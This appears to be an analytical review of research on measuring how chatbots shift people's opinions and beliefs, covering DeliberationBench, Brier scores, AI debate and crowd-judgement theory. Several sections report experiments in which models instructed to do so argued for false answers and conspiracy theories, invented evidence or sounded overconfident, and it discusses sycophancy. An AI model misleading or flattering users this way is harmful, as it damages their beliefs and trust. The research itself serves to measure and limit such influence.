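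These experiments show that a sycophantic chatbot can make people more extreme, but the models in *DeliberationBench* had no instructions to affirm people's views, so the result may not apply to them. Hruschka and Appel (2026) found in two experiments that a chatbot arguing against people's views reduced polarisation on the issue. The effect of a chat on disagreement may therefore depend largely on whether the model challenges people's views, which developers can change.

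There is also evidence against the sycophancy explanation. A Financial Times analysis, quoted in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, found that all the models it covered nudged people away from extreme positions, even when the models had information about a person's political leanings. If the models in *DeliberationBench* had done this, the spread of opinions should have fallen. The researchers could test for sycophancy directly by adding a condition in which the model must raise the best objections to the user's beliefs.

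### Similar shifts can have different causes

An AI advocate that invents statistics could score well on *DeliberationBench* if its assigned positions happened to match the direction of the poll on every proposal, because its listeners might move much as the poll's participants did. An honest discussion partner that gave people accurate but different information could score worse.

Kroner Dale and colleagues accept that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They therefore want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of whether models lead people to believe true things and represent different viewpoints fairly. This is a sensible reply, but it means that a good score is only some evidence against certain kinds of harmful influence, such as a consistent push toward positions that people tend to abandon when they deliberate. The score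 can't show that people had good reasons for changing their minds.

Some evidence suggests that AI chats and group discussions work differently. Goyal and colleagues studied a 2021 Deliberative Poll at 38 American colleges and universities, where 617 people met in 116 small groups. Language models rated 6,232 statements from the transcripts for how much each supported the proposal, whether it gave examples or anecdotes, and whether it introduced anything new. Each additional point of average support, on a 0–2 scale, was associated with a 1.6-point shift toward the proposal on a 0–10 scale. Even members who had said nothing about a proposal tended to move with their group. The link was stronger where speakers gave more examples and anecdotes, but the novelty of what they said made no detectable difference.

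In the persuasion contests, by contrast, the AI's advantage seemed to come from how many factual claims it could fit in. Perhaps discussion changes people's minds partly by showing them what other members think and why, while a chatbot does it mostly by supplying information. The transcripts can't confirm this, because a briefing might have changed people's opinions before they spoke. The contest models were also arguing for a side, unlike those in *DeliberationBench*.

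Average shifts also don't show who moved. On 41 of 44 questions in the 2023 Meta event, people's rank order changed more among those who deliberated than among those who only took the surveys. The difference was modest, with a median rank correlation between before and after of 0.33 for those who deliberated and 0.39 for the others. *DeliberationBench* has every listener's ratings from before and after the chat, so its data could be used to check whether talking to a model changes people's rank order as deliberation does or shifts everyone by a similar amount in the same direction.

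### Models may have read the results

The complete data from the 2019 poll are public, so the models' training data may include them or articles about them. A model could then repeat arguments from the briefings or tell users what participants concluded. Some of the match between chats and polls would come from this training data, so the match would be weaker evidence of how the model influences people on issues that nobody has polled this way.

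*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) provides indirect evidence on this. Wali and Tayyab had five models play participants in the 2019 poll, using 13 facts about each person, such as party, age, income and education. GPT-5.1 and Gemini played all 526 participants, and the other three models played a sample of 100. The models answered the poll's questions with and without its briefing materials. None of them reproduced the poll's results, although a model that had memorised the results could have done so.

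The failures were clearest on five questions about supporters of the opposing party. The real participants became 0.21 points less hostile on a 0–10 scale. The simulated participants changed as follows:

| Model | Change in hostility (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

This makes simple memorisation less likely, though it doesn't rule out contamination. GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction to the real participants on only 12 of the 47 policy questions, which are closer to those in *DeliberationBench*. A model could also have learned a briefing's arguments without being able to recall the poll's figures. The best solution would be to run the chats before the organisers of a new poll publish its materials and results.

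### Six models that look alike

For each of the 12 topics, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether the six models had affected opinions differently. Only emission targets showed a significant difference (p = 0.01), and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Even if all the models had the same effect, the chance of at least one p-value that low in 12 independent tests would be about 11 per cent.

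People rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most of these qualities. These differences had no detectable effect on how people's opinions changed. The researchers find the similarity in opinion change encouraging because it suggests that no popular model shifts opinions in its own direction.

The experiment may also have been too small to detect the differences. With 12 topics and six models, only about 43 people discussed a given topic with a given model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models that were told to persuade, using 19,145 participants in two experiments. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 22.4 percentage points, while Grok 4 raised it by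 18.8. When the models argued against a higher minimum wage, the figures were 15.9 and 12.7. *DeliberationBench* used both models, and 43 people per model on each topic would be far too few to detect gaps of this size.

Models can also differ in how they respond to the same instructions. Chen and colleagues found that telling GPT-4.1 to persuade with information reduced its effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, but the same instruction slightly increased the effects of Claude and Grok. The Financial Times analysis found that Grok nudged people toward the centre-right, while the other models nudged them toward the centre-left.

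A benchmark that scores ordinary models similarly could still be useful if it scored a bad model differently. *DeliberationBench* has not yet tested this, because it used only popular commercial models with their ordinary behaviour. A follow-up study could include a model told to present one side of each issue, or to favour its maker's interests on the chatbot proposals. If that model scored as well as the others, a good score would offer little reassurance.

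### A warning sign and not a training target

Kroner Dale and colleagues do not want developers to train models to score well on *DeliberationBench*. They write that a correlation of 1 is not necessarily the best result, but that a zero or, especially, a negative correlation is cause for concern. They are cautious partly because a different random sample of citizens might have changed their minds differently. Training toward the benchmark would also reward a model for steering people to the polls' results by any means that worked.

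The researchers hope that developers will report results in model cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. That would require regular new Deliberative Polls, because facts and attitudes change, and an experiment with human participants for every new model, which is expensive. The researchers therefore plan to have AI systems play the users, and to recruit people only when a simulation gives an unusual result.

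Wali and Tayyab's experiment shows a risk in this plan. Their simulated citizens went wrong in different ways depending on which model played them, so a test could raise a false alarm or miss a real problem because of the simulated user rather than the chatbot under test. Letting the simulated citizens read one another's responses did not solve the problem. GPT-5.1 then moved the wrong way on one of the five questions about the opposing party, down from four, but Gemini's shift grew from 6.5 times the human shift to 18 times. *Can LLMs deliberate?* likewise found that opinions moved apart in groups of models, whereas they converge in human groups.

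Simulating a user in a short chat may be easier than simulating a citizen at a Deliberative Poll. Wali and Tayyab's comparison was also somewhat unfair to the models, since in the main experiment the simulated citizens received only the briefing, while the real ones also had a weekend of discussion and expert panels. Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to check their simulated users against data from human experiments. That check should cover each group of users and each kind of issue, because a simulation can get the overall average right while misrepresenting how partisans respond.

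### When the model is right and the poll is wrong

Suppose participants in the 2021 climate poll had become more favourable to new nuclear plants, and later evidence showed that the plants cost far more than the briefing had suggested. A chatbot that gave its users the newer figures might make them less favourable to the plants. *DeliberationBench* would count this against the model, even though its users were better informed than the people in the poll.

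Hewitt and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend investigating each large disagreement between the chats and the poll to find out what moved people in each. They would be especially suspicious of a disagreement that benefits the company behind the model. An example would be if talking with a company's chatbot made people more willing to let chatbots use their online activity, while a Deliberative Poll had made people less willing.

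But an investigator who has to decide whether the chatbot or the poll had the better reasons can no longer rely only on the process being fair. For a wealth tax, that decision could reopen the political dispute the benchmark was meant to avoid. The decision is easier when people disagree about a fact, such as the cost of a power plant, because the investigator can check what they came to believe against the evidence.

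## Measure whether people end up believing what is true

A third way to judge influence is to count how many factual questions people answer correctly. Researchers compare answers from before and after a conversation, or from people who had the conversation and people who didn't. For example, if a chatbot and a Deliberative Poll leave people with different beliefs about the cost of a nuclear plant, researchers can check those beliefs against the actual cost.

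Measuring whether people end up believing what is true distinguishes teaching from misleading. Talking ten people into a false belief counts as a loss, whereas a persuasion contest would count it as a success. The measure also doesn't require assigning a position to argue for, so researchers can apply it unchanged to a chatbot, a discussion group, a search engine or a leaflet.

### Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score

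Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It does not measure how sure people are, so it misses cases where a conversation makes someone far too certain without changing their answers. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a well-calibrated person gives many statements a 70 per cent chance each of being true, about 70 per cent of them are true.

The Brier score combines the two. For each statement, a person gives a probability p that it is true. The researcher then averages (p − o)² over all the statements, where o is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. Someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

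Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten questions and get seven right. Ana is 70 per cent sure of every answer, so her score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Ben is 95 per cent sure of every answer, so his is 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.27. They are equally accurate, but Ben's score is worse than the 0.25 he would get by being 50 per cent sure of every answer.

Statisticians call the Brier score "proper" because people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If Ana thinks a statement has a 70 per cent chance of being true and reports p, her expected score is (p − 0.7)² + 0.21, which is lowest, and therefore best, when p is 0.7. Most of the experiments below report accuracy and confidence separately, which makes it harder to tell whether a rise in confidence was justified.

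### A quiz with persuaders on both sides of the truth

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested how AI affects accuracy by having it try to persuade people toward correct answers and toward incorrect ones. They recruited 1,242 people online, and 888 of them took a quiz of ten two-option questions on trivia, optical illusions and short-term forecasts. Some took the quiz alone, and the others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from late 2024.

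For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent right. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed accuracy compared with working alone. The DeepSeek figures come from a follow-up study with partly different questions, where people working alone got 75.3 per cent right.

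| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer (points) | Arguing for the wrong answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | +7.8 | −7.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 | −15.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +8.3 | −17.5 |

Claude was better than the humans at both teaching people and deceiving them, depending on which it was instructed to do. Averaged over the questions with honest and dishonest persuasion, people who chatted with Claude got about 69 per cent right, almost the same as people working alone. Without separating the two, researchers would have concluded that Claude made hardly any difference.

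People who already get 70 per cent right can gain at most 30 percentage points but can lose 70, so the larger falls in accuracy don't show that lying is easier than teaching. Even when Claude argued for the wrong answer, people chose the right one 55 per cent of the time.

The AI's lead over humans also depended on the model and the questions. DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than the humans when it argued for wrong answers, but not overall, and that comparison reused the human persuaders from the first study. When Liu and colleagues left out the questions that almost everyone got right or wrong on their own, Claude was still better than humans at persuading people to choose wrong answers, but no longer significantly better at persuading them to choose right ones.

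People became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. Claude's lead in persuasiveness started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, mainly because people followed it less often when it was wrong. If a quiz taker stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude's later advice 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. Human persuaders did not lose influence in the same situation. This is encouraging, but it required several questions on which people could judge the AI for themselves, which someone who asks a chatbot about one unfamiliar subject does not have.

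Chatting with Claude also left people more confident than chatting with a human or working alone. Claude used more words like "completely" and "totally", and in an exploratory analysis this accounted for part of its persuasive advantage. An AI that sounds equally certain whether it is right or wrong will tend to damage people's calibration even when it improves their accuracy.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

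*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that AI can correct false beliefs. In the study, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A separate experiment with 955 people, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that such conversations worked about as well when the researchers described the AI as a human expert, which suggests that the arguments matter more than who people think is making them.

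In those experiments the AI argued for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, also tested an AI that argued for conspiracy theories. Their four experiments had 3,996 participants, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Because participants started undecided, the AI had similar audiences and similar scope to change their beliefs whether it argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-checker rated 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true.

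In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief in the theory by 12.1 points on a 0–100 scale when arguing against it and raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for it. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects, so its safeguards apparently made little difference.

In the first experiment, people rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against them, and thought its arguments were stronger. These impressions did not protect them from being misled. A researcher who asked people how much they had learned would have ranked the misleading conversations higher.

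The truth did have some advantages. Of the people who heard the case against a theory, 16 per cent changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. When a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. But people were corrected immediately and told they had been misled, which rarely happens outside an experiment.

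People's willingness to speak publicly also changed differently from their beliefs. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the chat. Conversations against the theories reduced the proportion who would share a supporting post by about 24 percentage points, while conversations for the theories raised it by less than 9 points with every model. The participants never posted anything, but the result suggests that private belief and public talk need separate measures.

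### Accurate claims and accurate beliefs

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The instruction hardly changed how much the model reduced belief (11.0 points), but it cut how much the model increased belief to 4.6 points. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not do so, often because it began arguing against the theory once it started presenting facts.

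The model still misled people. False claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories had fallen from 22.8 per cent to 5.9 per cent, but when it followed its instructions, it kept about two thirds of its earlier effect. It could pick out suspicious-looking facts and omit the context that explained them. For example, someone arguing that the moon landing was staged can truthfully say that the flag appears to ripple, without mentioning that a rod held it up.

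A test therefore needs to check what listeners end up believing, even if it also checks the persuader's claims. This matters when interpreting *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which measured the accuracy of claims. Its 76,977 British participants discussed political issues with models told to persuade them. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81 per cent of the models' claims to be more accurate than not.

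Several changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

- Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade with information made it more persuasive, but only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.
- That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower.
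- Using a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product than the cause of the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A model that produces factual claims quickly may simply get more of them wrong. Requiring accuracy might then make an argument only slightly less persuasive when it concerns a policy with real evidence on both sides. It reduces persuasion more when the argument is for a conspiracy theory, perhaps because few true facts support it.

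Developers can also build the restriction into the model. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theories and argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points.

### Asking a chatbot or searching the web

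Most people who ask a chatbot about politics are looking something up, and nobody has told the chatbot to deceive them. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation with 1,147 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. Their ratings on the other two topics showed how much their answers would have changed without the research.

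People who researched topics with a chatbot came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by nearly the same amount as people who used a search engine. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says this held for all four topics. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for search engine users.

Other comparisons have had similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey had Americans look into crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, and about as much as those who used Google. Shortly before the November 2024 referendums, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters either a digital version of the official voter guide or a chatbot that drew on it. Those with the chatbot answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. Chatbots can evidently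 improve calibration as well as accuracy, at least when they draw on a reliable source.

One of Luettgau and colleagues' results seems to conflict with the quiz results. In a second experiment with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic made no detectable difference to what people learned. But the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so it may have pushed some people toward the truth and others away from it. Those effects could cancel out on average, as they nearly did with Claude. The participants were also doing research, so they may have treated the model as a reference book rather than an opponent.

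### Why groups solve a puzzle that individuals fail

A well-known puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason shows how discussion can improve accuracy. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 is irrelevant because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers.

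In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), Moshman and Geil gave college students a version of this puzzle. Of those working alone, 9 per cent solved it, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six.

The results suggest that some groups worked out an answer none of their members would have found alone. If every member had a 9 per cent chance of solving the puzzle alone, about 40 per cent of groups that size would include at least one solver, well short of the 75 per cent that succeeded. But the samples were small, with 32 students working alone and 20 groups. If the true solo rate were 20 per cent, around 70 per cent of groups would include a solver, which could explain most of the successes.

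In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested whether groups might also reach the right answer by deferring to whoever sounds most certain. They gave people arguments against their answers to several reasoning problems, with no sign of how confident the arguer was. Many people switched from a wrong answer to the right one, but hardly anyone switched from right to wrong. In groups, a member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident.

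Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory of reasoning (*Why Do Humans Reason?*, 2011) predicts this pattern. They propose that reasoning evolved mainly to persuade other people and to evaluate their arguments. People therefore easily find reasons for their own opinions and examine them lazily, but they look harder at the reasons others give for a conclusion they reject. A person working alone who has settled on E and 4 will probably find a justification and stop. In a group, somebody asks what turning over the 4 would prove. The theory implies that discussion should help less when everyone starts out agreeing, because nobody has a motive to ask.

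But the card puzzle is an unusually favourable case, because once someone explains why the 7 matters, the others can check the argument in their heads. A listener can't check a claim about a 1970s aviation law that way, and Costello and colleagues think this is why false evidence works so well in conversation. Even people who judge logic well can misjudge facts they have never heard before. Groups also often fail to share the facts their members do have, as the hidden profile experiments show.

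### Two opposed advocates against one

An AI can also face an opponent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested a method that AI safety researchers have proposed for supervising systems more capable than people. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides which is right.

The questions covered obscure topics in science and technology. One was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research and then lost interest. Each judge chose an answer, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a comparison condition, judges questioned a single copy, which argued for the true answer in some sessions and the false one in others.

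| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed advocates | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| One advocate | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |

After a debate between two advocates, 19 judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4 from right to wrong. After hearing a single advocate, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Judges who heard a single advocate switched more often (43 per cent, compared with 25 per cent after a debate) and gained the most confidence, but their accuracy did not improve.

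If we treat the average confidence figures as probabilities, we can roughly estimate the Brier scores. The score would have worsened from about 0.25 to 0.31 with one advocate, and improved from about 0.27 to 0.25 with two. So even after a debate, the judges may have done no better than people who answered 50 per cent every time, which would score 0.25. These estimates are approximate because we are treating everyone as equally confident, and the researchers did not label their scale in probabilities.

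The improvement in the debate condition is unlikely to be due to chance, but the sample is small. With 92 judges, the margin of error on the final 57.6 per cent is about ten points either way, so the true figure could be no better than guessing. The judges in this condition also started ten points lower than those who heard one advocate, which left them more room to improve.

The comparison is also slightly uneven, because one of the two advocates in a debate always argues for the truth, while a lone advocate does so only some of the time. The result therefore shows the value of hearing both sides when nobody knows which is honest. The quiz suggests that people do learn from one honest advocate, and this result doesn't contradict that.

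Carro and colleagues also report larger gains for panels. Majority votes by three judges went from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent correct, and votes weighted by confidence went from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. But the researchers formed these 72 panels afterwards, from people who had read the same debate, and the members had not voted as a group. Any benefit from combining their votes therefore comes from averaging across a crowd and is not evidence about discussion. The panels also reused judgements from the other conditions, so they do not independently confirm that debate works. Carro and colleagues call these results preliminary.

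In a test of discussion itself, 127 people read a debate and then talked about it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. These groups were far less successful than those given the card puzzle, possibly because nobody in the room could check the disputed facts and everyone had just read the same arguments. A longer discussion, or one among people who knew different things, might have worked better.

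None of these experiments gave the same questions to some people with an AI and to others in a discussion group. Comparing Moshman and Geil's 75 per cent with the 82 per cent that people scored with an honest Claude would be meaningless, because the tasks were so different. A fair comparison would need some questions that people can settle by reasoning and others that depend on outside facts, since discussion probably helps more with reasoning.

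### Questions without an answer key

Many political disagreements are only partly about facts. Estimates of how much money Britain would save by raising the state pension age vary, but that question has an answer, unlike the question of whether it is fair to make a bricklayer work two more years to save that money. Two people could agree on every figure and still vote differently. If a conversation changed one person's mind about fairness, a test of accuracy would record no change.

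In Luettgau and colleagues' experiment, researching a topic improved people's knowledge and also made them agree more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones. The shift was about the same for chatbots and search engines. The facts people learned may have favoured progressive positions, or the sources in both conditions may have leaned that way. We can't tell which from the accuracy scores, because a person can become better informed while receiving a slanted selection of facts.

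One response is to score the factual items separately and report the change in opinion alongside them. This would at least reveal worrying cases, such as an AI shifting opinion on pensions by ten points while people's knowledge of pensions got worse. Few people would defend that influence by saying that the issue was partly about values. The opinion change would be easier to defend if knowledge improved, though that wouldn't prove the change was good.

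But the result then depends on which facts the test includes. A chatbot could teach someone six true facts about pension costs that all favour raising the pension age, and never mention that life expectancy differs between rich and poor areas. That person would get full marks on a test of those six facts. This is a practical problem, because in the conspiracy experiments a model that kept mostly to true claims still left people more convinced of something false.

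Researchers could reduce the problem by having supporters and opponents of a policy agree on the test questions in advance, including questions about facts that each side would prefer to avoid. The persuaders should not see these questions, and some should cover relevant facts that never came up in the conversation. This would penalise one-sided persuasion for the facts it left out.

Researchers can also test forecasts. People who disagree about raising the minimum wage often expect different effects on employment, so researchers can ask them for probabilities and calculate Brier scores once the employment figures are published. This takes months or years, and most policies that are never adopted will have no outcome to check. Even a perfect forecaster would still have to decide how many job losses to accept in exchange for higher wages.

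## Measure what happens to the judgement of the crowd

A Brier score describes one person's judgement, but some decisions depend on many people's judgements combined, as when a bank averages its analysts' forecasts. Researchers who study collective judgement therefore measure the accuracy of the crowd's average estimate. This average is often more accurate than most of the individual estimates, because guesses that are too high partly cancel out guesses that are too low. If an adviser pushes everyone in the same direction, less of the error cancels, and the average can become less accurate even while individual estimates improve.

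### Better individuals, worse crowd

Collective error is the squared distance between the crowd's average estimate and the truth. Average individual error is the squared distance between one person's estimate and the truth, averaged over everyone. These two quantities and the variance of the estimates (the square of the spread) always satisfy this equation:

collective error = average individual error − variance

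The proof starts from one person's error, x − T, where x is that person's estimate and T is the truth. If m is the crowd's average, the error equals (x − m) + (m − T), and its square is (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − T) + (m − T)². When this is averaged over the whole crowd, the first term becomes the variance. The second becomes zero because the distances above the average balance those below it. The third is the same for everyone and is the collective error. Average individual error is therefore variance plus collective error, which rearranges into the equation above. The social scientist Scott Page named this the diversity prediction theorem.

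Suppose the truth is 100 and four people estimate 60, 80, 120 and 160. They all consult a chatbot whose estimate is 80, and each person moves their estimate halfway toward it.

| | Estimates | Average | Average individual error | Variance | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60, 80, 120, 160 | 105 | 1,500 | 1,475 | 25 |
| Everyone moves halfway to 80 | 70, 80, 100, 120 | 92.5 | 425 | 368.75 | 56.25 |
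| Everyone moves halfway to 105 | 82.5, 92.5, 112.5, 132.5 | 105 | 393.75 | 368.75 | 25 |

Three of the four people end up closer to the truth after consulting the chatbot, and the fourth, who already agreed with it, does not change their answer. A test of individual accuracy would show a clear success, even though collective error has more than doubled.

In the last row of the table, people move halfway toward their own average instead. The variance falls by the same amount, but the crowd is exactly as accurate as before. So a crowd is harmed when its average moves away from the truth or, as here, past it, not by convergence itself. With these four people, any advice between 85 and 105 would have improved the crowd as well as its members.

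For the same reason, a change in spread is hard to interpret without a true answer. The spread of opinions rose after the chats in *DeliberationBench*, but support for a policy has no correct value, so we can't tell from the rise whether the crowd's judgement improved.

### What happens when people see each other's estimates

The best-known evidence that social influence harms a crowd's judgement comes from Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in sessions of 12, about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders in 2006. The students gave five estimates for each question and earned money for getting close. Between rounds they saw the average of the group's estimates, all 12 estimates, or nothing.

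Lorenz and colleagues found that when students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates became much less spread out and their confidence rose. The truth also tended to lie closer to the edge of the group's range of estimates. The researchers scored its position from 0 (outside the range) to 6 (in the middle), and seeing others' estimates lowered the score by about one point.

Despite the paper's title, collective error fell slightly. The variance shrank too, so by the error identity individual error must also have fallen. But the group became less useful to an outsider, who would see a dozen similar, confident answers and trust them too much.

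The results also depend on how researchers average the estimates. On the murder question, the true figure was 198, but the arithmetic mean of the students' first guesses was 838 because a few people guessed far too high. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to huge guesses, was 174. Lorenz and colleagues calculated collective error from the logarithms of the guesses for this reason, but they showed students the arithmetic mean. Most people had guessed too low, so seeing the inflated mean moved their guesses up toward the truth, which may explain the slight improvement.

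*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes a larger experiment, first published in 2017, that tested whether it matters who influences whom. The 1,040 participants were split into networks of 40 and estimated quantities such as the number of candies in a jar. After each of the first two rounds, they saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and could revise their own. In half of the networks everyone had the same number of connections, and in the other half one randomly chosen person had far more than the rest.

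In the equal networks, individual error fell by 23 per cent and the error of the group's average fell by 10 per cent. In groups that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, the accuracy of the average did not change significantly. Becker suggests that accuracy improved in the networks because people with accurate estimates revised them less, so the others moved toward those estimates.

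In the networks with a central person, the result depended on that person's first guess. The error of the average fell by 43 per cent when that guess pulled the group toward the truth and rose by 19 per cent when it pulled the group away.

A follow-up from 2019, *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, examined groups whose members all supported the same party. As Carro and colleagues summarise the result, social influence made people more accurate about politically charged facts and reduced polarisation, although such groups might be expected to reinforce their members' biases. This result is encouraging for group discussion, but the participants exchanged only numbers. Partisans who could also argue, or choose which facts to mention, might have influenced one another differently.

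### Averaging the answers of small groups

In a study published in 2018, Navajas and colleagues tested actual conversation. They asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed questions in groups of five, and each group agreed on an answer. Carro and colleagues note that one minute of discussion was enough to improve accuracy. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of about 5,000 individual answers.

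Enlarging a crowd only removes errors that differ from person to person. If people tend to underestimate the height of the tower, the average of 5,000 guesses will still be too low. Since 20 people who had talked could beat 5,000 who hadn't, the discussions must have reduced some of this shared error.

To find out how, the researchers ran a second experiment, described in the preprint *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2017). In it, 100 students in 20 groups did the same task and then rated how much various procedures had helped them agree. According to a commentary published by WBGO (2018), a public radio station, they most often reported sharing arguments and reasoning together, and less often deferring to the person least willing to budge. These were the students' own impressions, though, and people may prefer to think that reasons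 persuaded them.

Better evidence comes from an experiment with 240 people in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Charreau and colleagues, 2026). Some groups were told to break each problem into parts, and others to combine their initial guesses. For example, a group estimating the number of countries in the Southern Hemisphere might work continent by continent. The groups that broke problems down were more accurate. A further study of 160 people found that the method helped groups more than it helped individuals.

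So discussion can produce new estimates as well as share existing ones. This may also explain why the groups in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment gained nothing from talking, since people can't work out whether the United States once banned supersonic flights by splitting the question into smaller estimates. The same limit would apply to many political questions, and Navajas and colleagues asked only general knowledge questions.

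### When talk helps

Group discussion does not reliably improve estimates. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) assigned 4,000 people to groups of 20, each of which answered one question. Half of the groups chatted freely by text for three minutes, and the others exchanged only numbers. The average estimate moved closer to the truth in 54 per cent of the groups that chatted and 45 per cent of those that exchanged numbers. Neither figure differs significantly from 50 per cent, so the study did not reproduce the benefit of exchanging numbers found in the 2017 experiment.

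Becker and colleagues could predict fairly well which discussions would help, using φ (phi), the share of people whose first estimate was on the same side of the average as the truth. On the Zurich murder question, the truth (198) was well below the average estimate (838). The median estimate was 170, so more than half of the estimates were also below the average, and φ was above one half.

Discussion improved the average in 69 per cent of groups when φ was above one half, but in only 40 per cent when it was below. Their explanation is that a few people dominate most discussions and pull the average toward their own view. If influence is unrelated to accuracy, φ is the probability that a dominant person pulls the average toward the truth. The data fit this explanation. Groups were more likely to improve when their most talkative member's estimate was on the same side of the average as the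 truth, and talkative members were hardly any more accurate than quiet ones.

Calculating φ requires knowing the answer, so a group facing a real decision can't use it. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, offer a measure that needs only the first estimates. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that concentrated influence tended to help when a few estimates were extremely high, as in Zurich. In such cases a few wild guesses distort the plain average, and a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have made one of them. Without such guesses, groups did better when influence was spread evenly.

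Discussion seems to affect votes differently from numerical estimates. In an experiment that Woon co-authored, groups voted on whether statements were true. Talking first made them more accurate when individuals were likely to be wrong, but less accurate when individuals were likely to be right. This can be consistent with Becker and colleagues' result, even though it looks like the opposite. When most people are right, a majority vote is already right, so discussion can only leave it unchanged or make it wrong. An average of numerical estimates can still improve, because it can be far off even when most estimates are on the same side of it as the true value.

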